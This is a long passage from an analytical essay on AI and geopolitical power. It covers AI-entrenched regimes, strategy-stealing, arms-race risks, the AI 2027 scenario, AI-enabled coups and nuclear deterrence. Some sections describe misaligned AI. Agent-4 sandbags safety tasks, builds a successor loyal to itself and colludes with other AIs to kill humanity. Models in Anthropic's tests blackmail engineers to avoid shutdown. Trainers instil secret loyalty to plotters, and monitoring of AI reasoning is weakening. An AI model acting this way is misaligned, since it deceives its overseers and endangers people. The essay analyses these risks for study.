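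AI could also read everything a secret police force collects. The East German Stasi had about 90,000 full-time employees in 1989 and collected far more than they could read. Amodei thinks that a sufficiently powerful system could probably break into any computer in the world, follow billions of conversations and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. Aschenbrenner adds near-perfect lie detection. The government might rarely need the police, because an AI companion that had known someone for years could talk them out of their doubts first.

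A ruler's heir may also abandon his system. Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain, chose Prince Juan Carlos to succeed him and had him swear loyalty to the principles of the regime. Franco died in 1975, and three years later Spain was a democracy with a new constitution. A ruler with advanced medicine might put off this problem for a very long time. He could also leave his instructions to an AI, which would follow them more faithfully than a human heir if its training had worked.

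A government could use the same method to preserve a set of rules instead of a man. It would write a constitution, add thousands of worked examples to settle hard cases, and train AIs to uphold it. It would keep copies of the AIs in many places and compare them regularly to find and replace any that had changed. The existing AIs would have to approve each new one before it went into service, and they would command the army. Human judges can't keep a constitution's meaning fixed like this, because they die and their successors read it differently. The US Supreme Court allowed racial segregation in 1896 and forbade it in public schools in 1954, under the same amendment. AI judges trained on the views of 1896 and protected from change would still allow it today.

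That example should worry people who want democracies to win. Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants societies to be able to correct their mistakes. A democracy that made its constitution permanent would lose that ability, even without a tyrant.

### Reasons to doubt that it would last

All these methods depend on AI that keeps following its owners' intentions for a very long time. Suppose a regime replaces its AI every year, and each replacement has a 1 percent chance of going wrong badly enough to end the regime. The regime has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. Having copies of the AI check one another would lower the yearly risk, but the copies could all share the same fault from training. The regime could also stop improving its AI, but only if no rival was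 still improving theirs, so its permanence depends on how complete its victory was.

The ruler must also decide whether anyone can change the AI's orders. If he keeps that right, the regime is safe only until he changes his mind, quarrels with his allies or trusts the wrong person with his password. If he gives it up, the AI has to apply fixed instructions to situations he never imagined. For example, loyalty laws written for a human population may have no clear meaning once most of the country's inhabitants are machines.

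A country that used superintelligence to take over the world might not fall as past regimes did. Hitler's thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years, and it and many other regimes that expected to last forever fell to disloyal soldiers, rebellious crowds, unreliable heirs or foreign armies. AI might remove all of these dangers except foreign armies, and a country that already controlled the whole world would not face any.

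The regime does not have to last forever for the argument to hold, though. Aschenbrenner says that the race will determine whether freedom and democracy survive "for the next century and beyond". A regime that lasted a hundred years would outlive nearly everyone now alive, and it is much more plausible than one that lasted ten thousand. Someone who cares mainly about people living today can almost ignore permanence, and leaving it out raises the chance in the simple calculation from 26 percent to 33. For someone who cares mainly about the distant future, permanence is the most important step, and the one for which past regimes provide the least evidence.

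## The case that several states will go on competing

There are two main reasons to expect several states to go on competing after advanced AI arrives. First, the technology is spreading, and no country leads in every part of it. Second, in theory, if every state has equally good AI that obeys it, each can copy whatever the others do, so none should gain on the rest. The first argument would fail if the leader's advantage started to grow very quickly, which the second assumes won't happen.

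### Ahead in different things

Colin Kahl, who was in charge of policy at the Pentagon under Joe Biden, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that there are several contests with different leaders. The contests are over the best models, the chips and data centers that run them, the standards that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. He thinks the most plausible result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies would sell the most advanced AI services, while Chinese companies would supply much of the world with cheaper and slightly less advanced systems and put AI into machines. He thought this more likely after Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its second most powerful chip to approved customers in China.

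*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, divides the industry more finely, into eight levels: raw materials, energy, chips, cloud computing, models, networks, devices and applications. It compares China with America and its partners at each level, scoring them from 0 to 4 using market shares. America does best at the levels that Washington talks about most, such as chips and models, but even there it relies on suppliers in Asia and Europe. Rhodium thinks China is the only country that could come close to supplying every level by itself.

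Each side could hurt the other. China controls so much of the supply of magnets and batteries that it could hold up American production of robots and self-driving cars. The rich democracies could shut out Chinese manufacturers, which need foreign customers, by agreeing on security standards for connected devices. But these pressures would restrain a country with superintelligence only until it found ways around them. Its AI might quickly design a motor that needs no Chinese magnets, and China's hold over magnets would then last about as long as it took to build a factory for the new motor.

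Other countries have less to bargain with. Segal says middle powers such as India and Japan hope that using AI well will count for as much as inventing it. He doubts this will work if the best AI keeps needing enormous amounts of money and electricity and starts to improve itself, because countries that are behind might then never catch up.

Foreign policy experts are split over how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reported a survey of more than 350 experts about the world in 2035. Forty-six percent expected only two or three actors to be able to build such AI, while 54 percent expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to. Only about a tenth chose answers near the middle of the scale. The council suggests that the experts may disagree about whether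 AI will keep improving as developers add computing power, or about what counts as AI spreading.

### The gap in December 2026

For most of 2026, Chinese models seemed to be catching up. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the best Chinese models 2.7 percent behind the best American ones. Bloomberg Intelligence, which measures the gap differently, put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 percent.

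By early December the gap between the best American and Chinese models was wide again. On the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 points and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47. In January the gap had been only 4 points. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reported these figures in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Part of the change comes from a new version of the test, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that the AI must carry out by itself. But American models have also improved faster. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

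The same figures weaken one part of Kahl's forecast. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 42 at $5.08. Few customers will choose a worse model at five times the price. Some may still prefer Chinese models because many are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Rhodium points out that nobody can take such a model away from its users. Anthropic, by contrast, shut off its Fable 5 model for everyone days after launch, when somebody found a way around its safeguards.

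For the dispute about rivalry, a lead measured in months is more useful than one measured in points, because it shows how long a rival would have to wait. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, found that Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models from any country were only four months behind the best closed ones. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models might trail by up to nine months.

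All such estimates are rough. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, companies release models weeks or months apart, so there is rarely an American model with the same score as a given Chinese one. An analyst has to use the next better American model, the next worse one or a smooth curve drawn through them all, and each method gives a different answer.

America's lead in computing power and money is much larger. Kahl wrote in January 2026 that American companies controlled about 70 percent of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese companies about 10 percent. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers. The AI Index of 2026 puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, up from $109 billion in 2024. Chinese private investment was about $9 billion in 2024,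 not counting state spending.

China is only seven months behind the United States, though a country with a seventh of the computing power would normally be further behind. This is partly because Chinese companies use smuggled chips, rent computers abroad, and train their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. Rhodium warns that Washington could make all of this harder. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones, so the failure of one Chinese company would not end China's effort. But if Chinese models have stayed close mainly by copying, tighter controls could widen the gap just as AI begins to speed up its own development.

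### From AGI to power

Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, argues in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that the first country to get AGI would not automatically become dominant. He says the country would have to turn the technology into wealth and influence, which means the AGI must do specific valuable jobs at a lower cost than the alternatives. An AGI that cost more to run than the engineers it replaced might be a technical achievement without making its country any stronger.

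Stokes describes five ways in which AGI could raise or lower a country's power:

- It could increase economic growth and productive capacity, for example by designing better factories.
- It could give a country more influence over the world's information, if people everywhere got their news and advice from that country's AI.
- It could provide new military capabilities, such as better planning or cyberattacks.
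- It could go out of control on a large scale and damage the country that built it.
- It could change politics. If AGI put millions of people out of work, for instance, their government might become too busy at home to compete abroad.

A country could therefore become weaker by building AGI first. If a Chinese AGI took over China's power grid, the United States would gain relative to China even without an AGI of its own, provided that the Chinese AGI did not harm other countries too.

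Stokes then divides the rivalry into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to getting it, only one has it, and both have it. The two countries compete with AGI on both sides only in the last phase, which the world might not reach peacefully. Stokes recommends an exercise to test when and how America might step in to stop China if it gets close to AGI. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes also thinks it is time to consider military strikes on Chinese data centers. If China still got AGI first, Stokes would want America to be ready to copy or steal it.

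The phases may also be hard to tell apart, because there may be no clear moment when AGI arrives and no way for outsiders to see it. A government might then bomb a data center that was years from achieving AGI, or learn of its rival's AGI only after the rival had used it for months.

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive, but he and Stokes are partly discussing different levels of AI. Stokes defines AGI as AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, and it is reasonable to doubt that AI at that level would let one country quickly dominate another. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on superintelligence, which might follow soon after AGI. If it does, even a short period in which only one country has AGI could decide the outcome.

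### If every state has equally good AI

The theoretical argument starts from the opposite situation, in which nobody's AI is better than anybody else's. It comes from an essay on a different subject, Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Christiano asked whether people who controlled 99 percent of the world's resources could expect to keep that share if AIs with their own aims controlled the other 1 percent.

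The name comes from game theory. In some games, such as Hex, an extra move never hurts a player. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then steal that method, and both would win, which is impossible. So the second player cannot have a sure way to win. The proof shows only that one player cannot have a method the other is unable to steal, not how to play well.

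Christiano assumes that something similar holds for the future of the world. For any strategy that an AI with its own aims could use to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources can use a matching strategy and gain a similar amount. If the AI makes money by trading shares, people can have their own AI make the same trades. The influence they gain must be *flexible*, meaning they can use it for whatever they later decide they want, because people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

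The same reasoning applies to rival states. Suppose three states hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of the world's resources, and each has equally capable AI aligned to its government.

1. Divide all the resources into ten equal blocks. The largest state has five, the next has three and the smallest has two.
2. Any strategy that works for one block is open to every other block, since all have the same resources and equally good AI.
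3. If every block uses the best strategy available, no block has an advantage, so each can expect a tenth of all future influence.
4. Adding up the blocks gives the three states 50, 30 and 20 percent again.

On this argument, AI does not change the balance of power, even if it changes everything else. If the smallest of the competing states has a fifth of the world's wealth now, it would still have a fifth in a hundred years, though the world would be far richer.

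A state that is certain to keep half of the world's influence can expect 50 percent, but so can a state with an even chance of getting all of it or nothing. The argument would therefore still hold if the states fought a war that left one of them in control of everything, as long as their chances of winning matched their resources. To predict that several states will survive, the argument also needs the premise that most governments would rather be sure of keeping what they have than gamble it on a war.

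The strategy-stealing argument also largely leaves out alliances. The two smaller states together have as much as the largest and can copy anything it does. But if the largest allies with the smallest, they hold 70 percent, and the middle state, with 30 percent, cannot copy a strategy that requires 70 percent. Christiano notes that a majority can steal a minority's strategies but not the other way around, and that a majority can often stop a minority from acting. The middle state's future then depends on diplomacy, as it would have in the eighteenth century.

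### Where the argument breaks down

Christiano lists eleven ways in which his assumption could fail. Most of them apply to states as well.

He thinks the most important one is that people may not be able to make AI do what they want. It could also be easier to make AI serve some aims than others. A government that wants as many missiles as possible can train its AI to make more by counting them, but one that wants its citizens to be free and well informed has no such number to use. If training works best with aims that are easy to measure, the first government gets more out of the same technology and its share grows.

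Threats are another problem. Christiano imagines a world in which 99 percent of the agents want one thing, 1 percent want another, and the 1 percent threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. The majority cannot copy this, because it would be threatening to destroy its own 99 percent. Likewise, the state with 20 percent might demand a third of everything and threaten to release a plague if refused. The largest state could make the same threat, but it would be less believable because that state would lose much more. Christiano is unsure how serious this problem is, but can imagine it being a big deal. Threats would change the states' shares without necessarily reducing the number of powers, and a small state that can do terrible damage may be harder to absorb.

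States also differ in how much they care about power in the distant future. Suppose the smallest of three states invests all 20 of its units in building up its strength. The largest invests 25 and the middle one 15, which is half of what each has, and they spend the rest on comfortable lives. The total invested is 60, so if influence follows investment, the smallest state ends up with a third of the world's influence and the middle state with only a quarter. Christiano thinks impatient people lose a share of influence once and do not keep losing more. He adds that a majority could win some of it back, for instance by taxing savers, but no authority can tax one state for the benefit of another.

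A government with scruples also gives up strategies that its rival may use, for example if it won't let its AI read private messages or won't skip a safety test. Christiano worries less about recklessness, because he thinks somebody trying to kill everyone is a greater danger than an accident. AI research may be an exception, since an accident there could produce something that is trying to kill everyone.

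Economies of scale can also give one state better AI than the others. Suppose that training the best AI takes 40 percent of the world's computing power. The largest of the three states can do it alone, but the other two would have to work together and agree on who controls the result. Until they do, the assumption that all three have equally good AI is false. Rhodium gives a real example from manufacturing, where it says that America cannot match China's scale by itself and only a coalition can.

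AI may also be better at persuading people of some things than of others. A simple ideology might spread more easily than a complicated set of values, and people who hold the complicated values could not copy that advantage. Christiano notes that people can protect themselves from manipulation by strictly controlling how they talk to others, but that many would hate to live that way. A government that already censors its citizens would give up less by adopting such controls than a democracy would.

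Wei Dai objected in a comment on Christiano's essay that an AI that defers to people will respect their mistakes, so it will do worse than an AI that pursues a goal without asking anyone. Between states, a government that checked its AI's decisions might lose to one that handed everything over. Christiano answered that people would tell their AI to gain influence for them while making sure they stayed in control, rather than give it narrow orders such as starting a car company. The AI could then choose its own methods, but it would still have to spend effort on keeping its owners in charge, while its rival could spend that effort on winning.

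Christiano concludes that his assumption is close enough to the truth to act on, though not strictly true. Most readers of the Alignment Forum, where he posted the essay, seem less convinced. Among the 23 who put a probability on that conclusion, the median was 28 percent, and only four gave it more than 50 percent.

### Many obedient AIs

A state can benefit from copying a rival's strategy only if it survives the first use of that strategy. If the best strategy is a surprise attack that leaves the victim unable to respond, having an equally good AI that could have done the same doesn't help the victim. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, worries about this danger. He thinks it will probably be possible to build AI that follows orders, and in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) he asks what would happen next.

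Herd expects the first AGIs to obey particular people, partly because this is easier than building AI that cares about everyone, and partly because the people in charge of AGI projects like power. Whoever built one first could try to stop everyone else from doing the same, but unless progress were very sudden, this would require sabotage and then constant monitoring. These measures could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try them. So more and more states and groups would get AGIs that could improve themselves. Eventually somebody would order theirs to hide, build robot factories underground or even away from Earth, and develop weapons until it could defeat everyone else.

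He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. All the players would be better off if nobody attacked, but each is afraid of being second. The risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of players. If, for illustration, each owner of such an AGI had a 1 percent chance of attacking in any given year, whatever the others did, the chance of at least one attack within twenty years would be about 45 percent with three owners and more than 99 percent with thirty.

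Several readers disagreed. One thought the argument contradicted itself, because if attacking first wins, the first country with AGI could stop everyone else from building it, and if stopping them is too hard, attacking first doesn't win. Another replied that an attack could succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so decent leaders would put it off and the worst one would eventually do it. This answers the objection, but it assumes the attacker can still beat rivals who have had time to prepare.

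Others doubted that attack is so much easier than defense. One reader thought this might be true of biological weapons but saw little reason to expect it of every other kind. Herd, though, thinks explosions are harder to stop than to set off by surprise. Another reader questioned whether more players would mean more danger. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and each has to consider that the rest of the world might unite against whoever used one. If AGI worked the same way, each owner's chance of attacking would fall as the number of owners rose, and the calculation above would overstate the danger. But the comparison is weaker if an AGI can prepare in secret, since other countries cannot unite against an attacker they have not noticed.

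A further objection is that every leader would have superhuman advice. If an arms race were likely to end in disaster and there were a way to cooperate, the AIs would presumably tell them so. This advice would help prevent mistakes, but it would do little to restrain a leader who understood the danger and thought he could win, or who expected another leader to attack.

After the discussion, Herd still thought that a handful of governments with superintelligence could survive for a while, but not indefinitely unless their AIs found some new way to cooperate. He thinks the spread of AI would keep any one country from dominating but also make a catastrophic war more likely. More than half of the experts in the CFR survey expect AI to spread to dozens of states and groups by 2035. Herd hopes that the first leaders to talk to a superhuman AGI will see the danger, ban the building of any more,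 and share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept the ban. Those governments would have to trust a few rivals with a technology they had given up themselves.

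## Whether any country would control the AI it builds

Governments can use AI to dominate one another, or to keep one another in check, only if the AI follows their orders. Some AI researchers expect that it won't once it is much smarter than humans. If these researchers are right, the United States and China are racing to build something that will take power from both of them, and their rivalry matters only because it makes them build it faster.

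### Why there might be no winner

The argument starts with how companies train AI. They give a system a huge number of tasks and score the results, and training strengthens whatever inside the system led to high scores. Programmers don't write its aims directly. A grader can check whether a program runs, but often can't tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. The system may therefore end up pursuing high scores, or control of more computers, and behave well only while somebody is watching.

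A chatbot with slightly wrong aims does little harm. But if a system far smarter than its makers had such aims, it could recognize that they would retrain it or shut it down if they found out. More money, computers and weapons would also help it pursue almost any aim, so it would have good reason to be helpful until it had them. It might not need to break out of its data center, because governments that feared each other would put it in charge of their networks, factories and drones.

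An AI whose only aim was to finish its current task would have no reason to plan for next year, so the argument doesn't apply to every aim. But companies want AI that can run months-long projects, and training for such work rewards planning ahead.

Even if the argument is correct, rivalry matters most when alignment is hard but not extremely hard. If six more months of safety research would be enough, a race that removes them could doom everyone. If ordinary care is enough, the hurry does little harm. If the work takes thirty years, a six-month pause by one country would not be enough, and only a long halt everywhere would help.

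### Two endings

*AI 2027* gives the most detailed account of how this could happen. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4, which together make a year's progress in AI algorithms every week. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

OpenBrain's safety researchers notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety tasks when they add random noise to its workings, which suggests that it has been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Their evidence is inconclusive, and Agent-4 runs the company's computer security. After somebody leaks the researchers' memo to the press, the government and the company set up a joint committee to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

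In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain makes quick changes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. China's leader, frightened by his own scientists, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's managers ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" Agent-5 then persuades American generals that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same claim about America in Beijing. Both countries let AI build robot armies. In 2029 the AIs negotiate a peace under which the two countries replace them with a single AI that they design together. The new AI is supposed to look after both peoples, but it actually serves the AIs that designed it, which have agreed not to fight each other. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

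In the other ending, two members change their votes and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down. Engineers cut off the memory that Agent-4's copies share and question the copies separately. The copies tell contradictory lies, and OpenBrain shuts them down. It then builds AIs that reason in readable English, so researchers can see how each attempt at training has gone wrong and try again. OpenBrain loses its whole lead in the process. In response, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct private industry, to move other American companies' computers to OpenBrain. The company now has half of the world's AI computing power, five times as much as DeepCent, and slowly regains the lead.

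China cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it chooses a quick safety method that does not work. In July 2028, China's AI secretly offers the American AI a deal to let the Americans overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of the resources in space. The American AI is loyal and reports the whole conversation to the White House. In 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years, and countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

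Which country was ahead makes no difference in the first ending. It matters a great deal in the second, where America can slow down only because it has so many more computers, and China loses because its AI betrays it. Losing control of AI could therefore decide the rivalry rather than make it irrelevant, if it happened to only one side and that side's AI bargained instead of fighting.

Even in the second ending, a committee controls the AI. Its members are five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Kokotajlo and colleagues find it plausible that the committee would eventually give up its power to Congress and the public, but also that it would keep that power for good.

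They do not recommend either ending, and they admit that the second makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. Their scenario also has one American company well ahead of the others. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals that are only a month behind, which is closer to the real situation at the start of 2026. A company in that position would have to hurry even if China had no AI, so national rivalry is not the only cause of the danger.

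In 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, its account of what ought to happen. As Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario, the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

### The odds of a single winner

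In *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong puts numbers on these possibilities. The leading project has a 2/3 chance of trying to make one country dominant and a 1/3 chance of trying for an outcome in which several countries keep their power. An attempt at domination has a 1/4 chance of avoiding catastrophe, which here means that humanity dies out or loses control of its future. An attempt at sharing power has a 3/4 chance. The probabilities of the three outcomes follow:

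- One country dominates: 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or about 17 percent.
- Several countries share power: 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, or 25 percent.
- Catastrophe: the remaining 7/12, or about 58 percent.

Attempts at domination account for 50 of those 58 percentage points (2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2). A reader objected that the essay seemed to treat domination by one country as the default. The author replied that the most likely result is an AI takeover while countries are trying to beat each other or failing to cooperate.

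The inputs are one person's guesses with no data behind them. Changing them shows which guesses matter most:

| Assumptions | One country dominates | Several share power | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the essay | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| Chance of an attempt at domination falls to 1/3 | 8% | 50% | 42% |
| Attempts at domination avoid catastrophe half the time | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Both kinds of attempt avoid catastrophe half the time | 33% | 17% | 50% |
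| Both kinds avoid catastrophe nine times in ten | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Making attempts at domination half as common reduces the risk of catastrophe as much as halving the chance that each attempt ends in catastrophe. But several countries will probably share power if attempts become rarer, whereas if attempts become safer instead, a single dominant country is more likely than shared power.

The safety argument for cooperation depends on the gap between 1/4 and 3/4. If both kinds of attempt were equally safe, the risk of catastrophe would not depend on how often countries try to dominate. The author explains the gap by saying that countries in a race neglect safety and that a dominant power could misuse its AI. Both reasons are plausible, but the gap may also have another cause. Countries probably cooperate more readily when AI improves slowly and with clear warning signs, and AI is safer in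 those conditions anyway. Persuading governments to cooperate during a very fast intelligence explosion might not give them a 3/4 chance.

Under the assumptions in the last row, the most likely outcome is that one country dominates, even though governments behave just as they do in the first row. Two people who agree completely about politics can therefore disagree about whether one country will dominate, if only one of them expects AI to do what its makers want.

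### What developers could do in 2026

Developers can already influence how their models behave in situations they were not trained for, though not reliably. Anthropic found in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this. Training a model on thousands of similar temptations improved its score on the test, but separate audits still found as much misbehavior as before. Training a model to advise people about their own moral dilemmas worked just as well on the test, with far less data, and also improved its behavior elsewhere. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow helped too.

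These results suggest that alignment is not hopeless. They also show how easily a company, or a government in a hurry, could mistake a better test score for a more trustworthy AI. The auditors in these experiments examined models they could still understand fairly well, whereas a superintelligence might notice the audit and adjust its behavior.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release, says that "alignment is not solved". Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cites recent incidents in which models did things their developers had not intended, including one during AISI's own testing. Because developers cannot guarantee that a model will behave well, they often use another AI to monitor its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it plans.

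Developers may not be able to oversee AI by reading its reasoning for much longer. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on interviews with 25 experts to examine how such oversight could get worse. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties it depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. This does not show that today's models are plotting against anyone. But people keep control in the better ending of *AI 2027* because they can read an AI's reasoning, and real developers may lose much of that ability before they build anything as capable as Agent-4.

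### Companies and governments

If training does work, somebody must decide what values the AI should have. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught models different written descriptions of how they should behave and then gave them identical further training. The models could end up with different values depending on the description. Whoever writes the description therefore has considerable influence over the AI, and at present AI companies write it.

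An AGI built by a company will by default obey the company's chief executive or governing bodies, according to *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. A chief executive could outwit the board, make a deal with it or, once he had AGI, ignore it. If he respected the board's authority, the largest shareholders, who are a small part of any society, would have the final say.

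The English East India Company ruled much of India for its shareholders, so Forethought is wrong to object that nobody has tested corporate governance as a way of exercising political power. By 1803 the company had an army of about 260,000, twice the size of Britain's. It kept collecting taxes through the Bengal famine of 1770, which killed a large part of the population. Parliament tightened its control of the company from 1773, but the British government did not take over its territories until 1858, a century after the company conquered Bengal.

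Forethought expects a government to step in much sooner if a company is about to become extremely powerful. The government starts with far more force than the company, can monitor it and can threaten to seize it. But a company may keep its best AI secret until very late. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that seizing data centers from unwilling chief executives would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". In their scenario, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when his employees protest. Officials may also depend on the company too much to confront it, as some at the National Security Agency already depend on Anthropic's Mythos. If an intelligence explosion takes months, a company might stay independent just by being useful until its AI could defend it.

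The Chinese government would probably meet less resistance. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, criticized China's financial regulators. Less than two weeks later they stopped his other company, Ant Group, from selling shares to the public, and he stayed out of sight for months.

A government takeover might not make anyone safer. Forethought warns that officials who stepped in at the last moment would set up the new project hastily. A president who seized the leading AI company would also gain the power that had made it dangerous.

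### How a few people could seize a state

Perfectly obedient robot soldiers could put a dictator in power as well as keep him there. Forethought examined this danger in *AI-enabled coups*, and Kokotajlo and colleagues describe several ways such a coup could happen. In an open coup, a president could argue that military AIs should obey him personally because he is commander in chief, then use them against his opponents once they were stronger than the human army. In a secret one, a chief executive and a few security staff could train their company's AI to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. That AI would pass on its loyalty to each new AI it helped build, until secretly loyal AIs ran the army and much of the government.

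If a company's rules require its AI to follow the chief executive's orders, he could also order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him alone. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would probably be legal.

Someone could also take over without using force. A president could replace his subordinates with loyal AIs and get superhuman political advice, while his rivals got none or got deliberately flawed advice. Elections might continue, but he would always win. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, emphasized in a December 2025 interview with Qureshi that power could become concentrated gradually, without a deliberate coup.

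Developers could make a coup much harder. They could train AI to obey the law, and to stay out of a constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. They could record everything that powerful people ask of the AI and let those people's colleagues read the records, as OpenBrain's committee does. Hadshar would like several branches of government to have the best AI. Methods that reveal an AI's own hidden aims should also reveal a hidden loyalty to its makers, so weaker oversight would also make coups easier. But safeguards help only if someone other than the plotters installs them, and an AI that can refuse a president's illegal orders has to judge for itself which orders are illegal.

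Coup plotters who relied on AI would be taking a great risk themselves. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader pointed out that they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it. They would have given it control of the country if it was secretly misaligned, but if it handed power back to them, that would be evidence that alignment was working.

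### What it would mean for a country to win

If nobody controls the AI, "America wins" or "China wins" means only that the data centers were in that country.

If the AI obeys a head of government, one person wins. An American president would no longer need to respect the courts, Congress or the next election. In China, Communist Party elders forced out one general secretary in 1987 and another in 1989, but they could not have done that to a leader whose AI commanded the army and read their messages. Most of the Party would therefore lose power if China won in this way.

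If a company won the AI race, its country would benefit only as long as the government could still tax and regulate the company. If the government could not, an American who owned no shares in a winning American company might have no more influence over it than a Brazilian would. If a Chinese company won, the Communist Party would probably take control of it, provided that the Party acted before the company's AI could resist.

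If Congress controlled the AI, "America wins" would mean roughly what most Americans take it to mean. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that a larger group is more likely to include a meaningful number of people who care about outsiders. If one in ten powerful people would speak up for outsiders, a committee of ten would have about a 35 percent chance of including none of them. Congress, with 535 members, would include about fifty, though they could still lose every vote. Congress is also slow, and in the scenario the vice president uses this as an excuse to leave the AI with the committee. China's legislature has nearly 3,000 members, but it approves almost everything the Party's leaders put before it, so giving it formal control of the AI would change little.

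An AI that followed a written constitution could refuse some of its rulers' orders in either country. But somebody would have to settle unclear cases and approve changes, and Forethought expects the project's governing board to keep that authority by default. The wording might also leave much to interpretation. For example, China's constitution promises freedom of speech, but it also describes the Communist Party's leadership as the defining feature of Chinese socialism, and the AI's trainers would have to decide which takes priority. If they chose freedom of speech, many Americans might prefer a Chinese victory to a victory by an American president who no longer had to face elections.

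## Whether a lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

A country that built superintelligence and kept control of it would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. If it could not stop them from using those weapons, it could not simply dictate to them, and several states would probably keep competing however far ahead one of them was. If its AI could disarm them, the first country to build superintelligence might well decide the future. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects that AI could disarm them. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he writes that the military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

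### What nuclear weapons protect

The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's wealth but little power to make it do anything it strongly opposes. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. Winter-Levy gave this example when they explained their argument to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that runs a podcast.

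The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point in an essay in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Before nuclear weapons, a country like North Korea would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Fearon compares conflict in that era to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker, and Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

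Nuclear deterrence protects only what a government would risk destruction to keep, chiefly its own survival and its main territory. A country with much better AI could still defeat its rival's non-nuclear allies or seize a disputed island. Deterrence therefore limits what the leading country can demand but does not end the rivalry.

### Why nearly perfect is not enough

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. The United States keeps its weapons in underground silos, on submarines and on bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. An attacker could try to destroy all these weapons, block the order to fire them, or shoot down the missiles in flight. It would probably have to do all three at once, within minutes.

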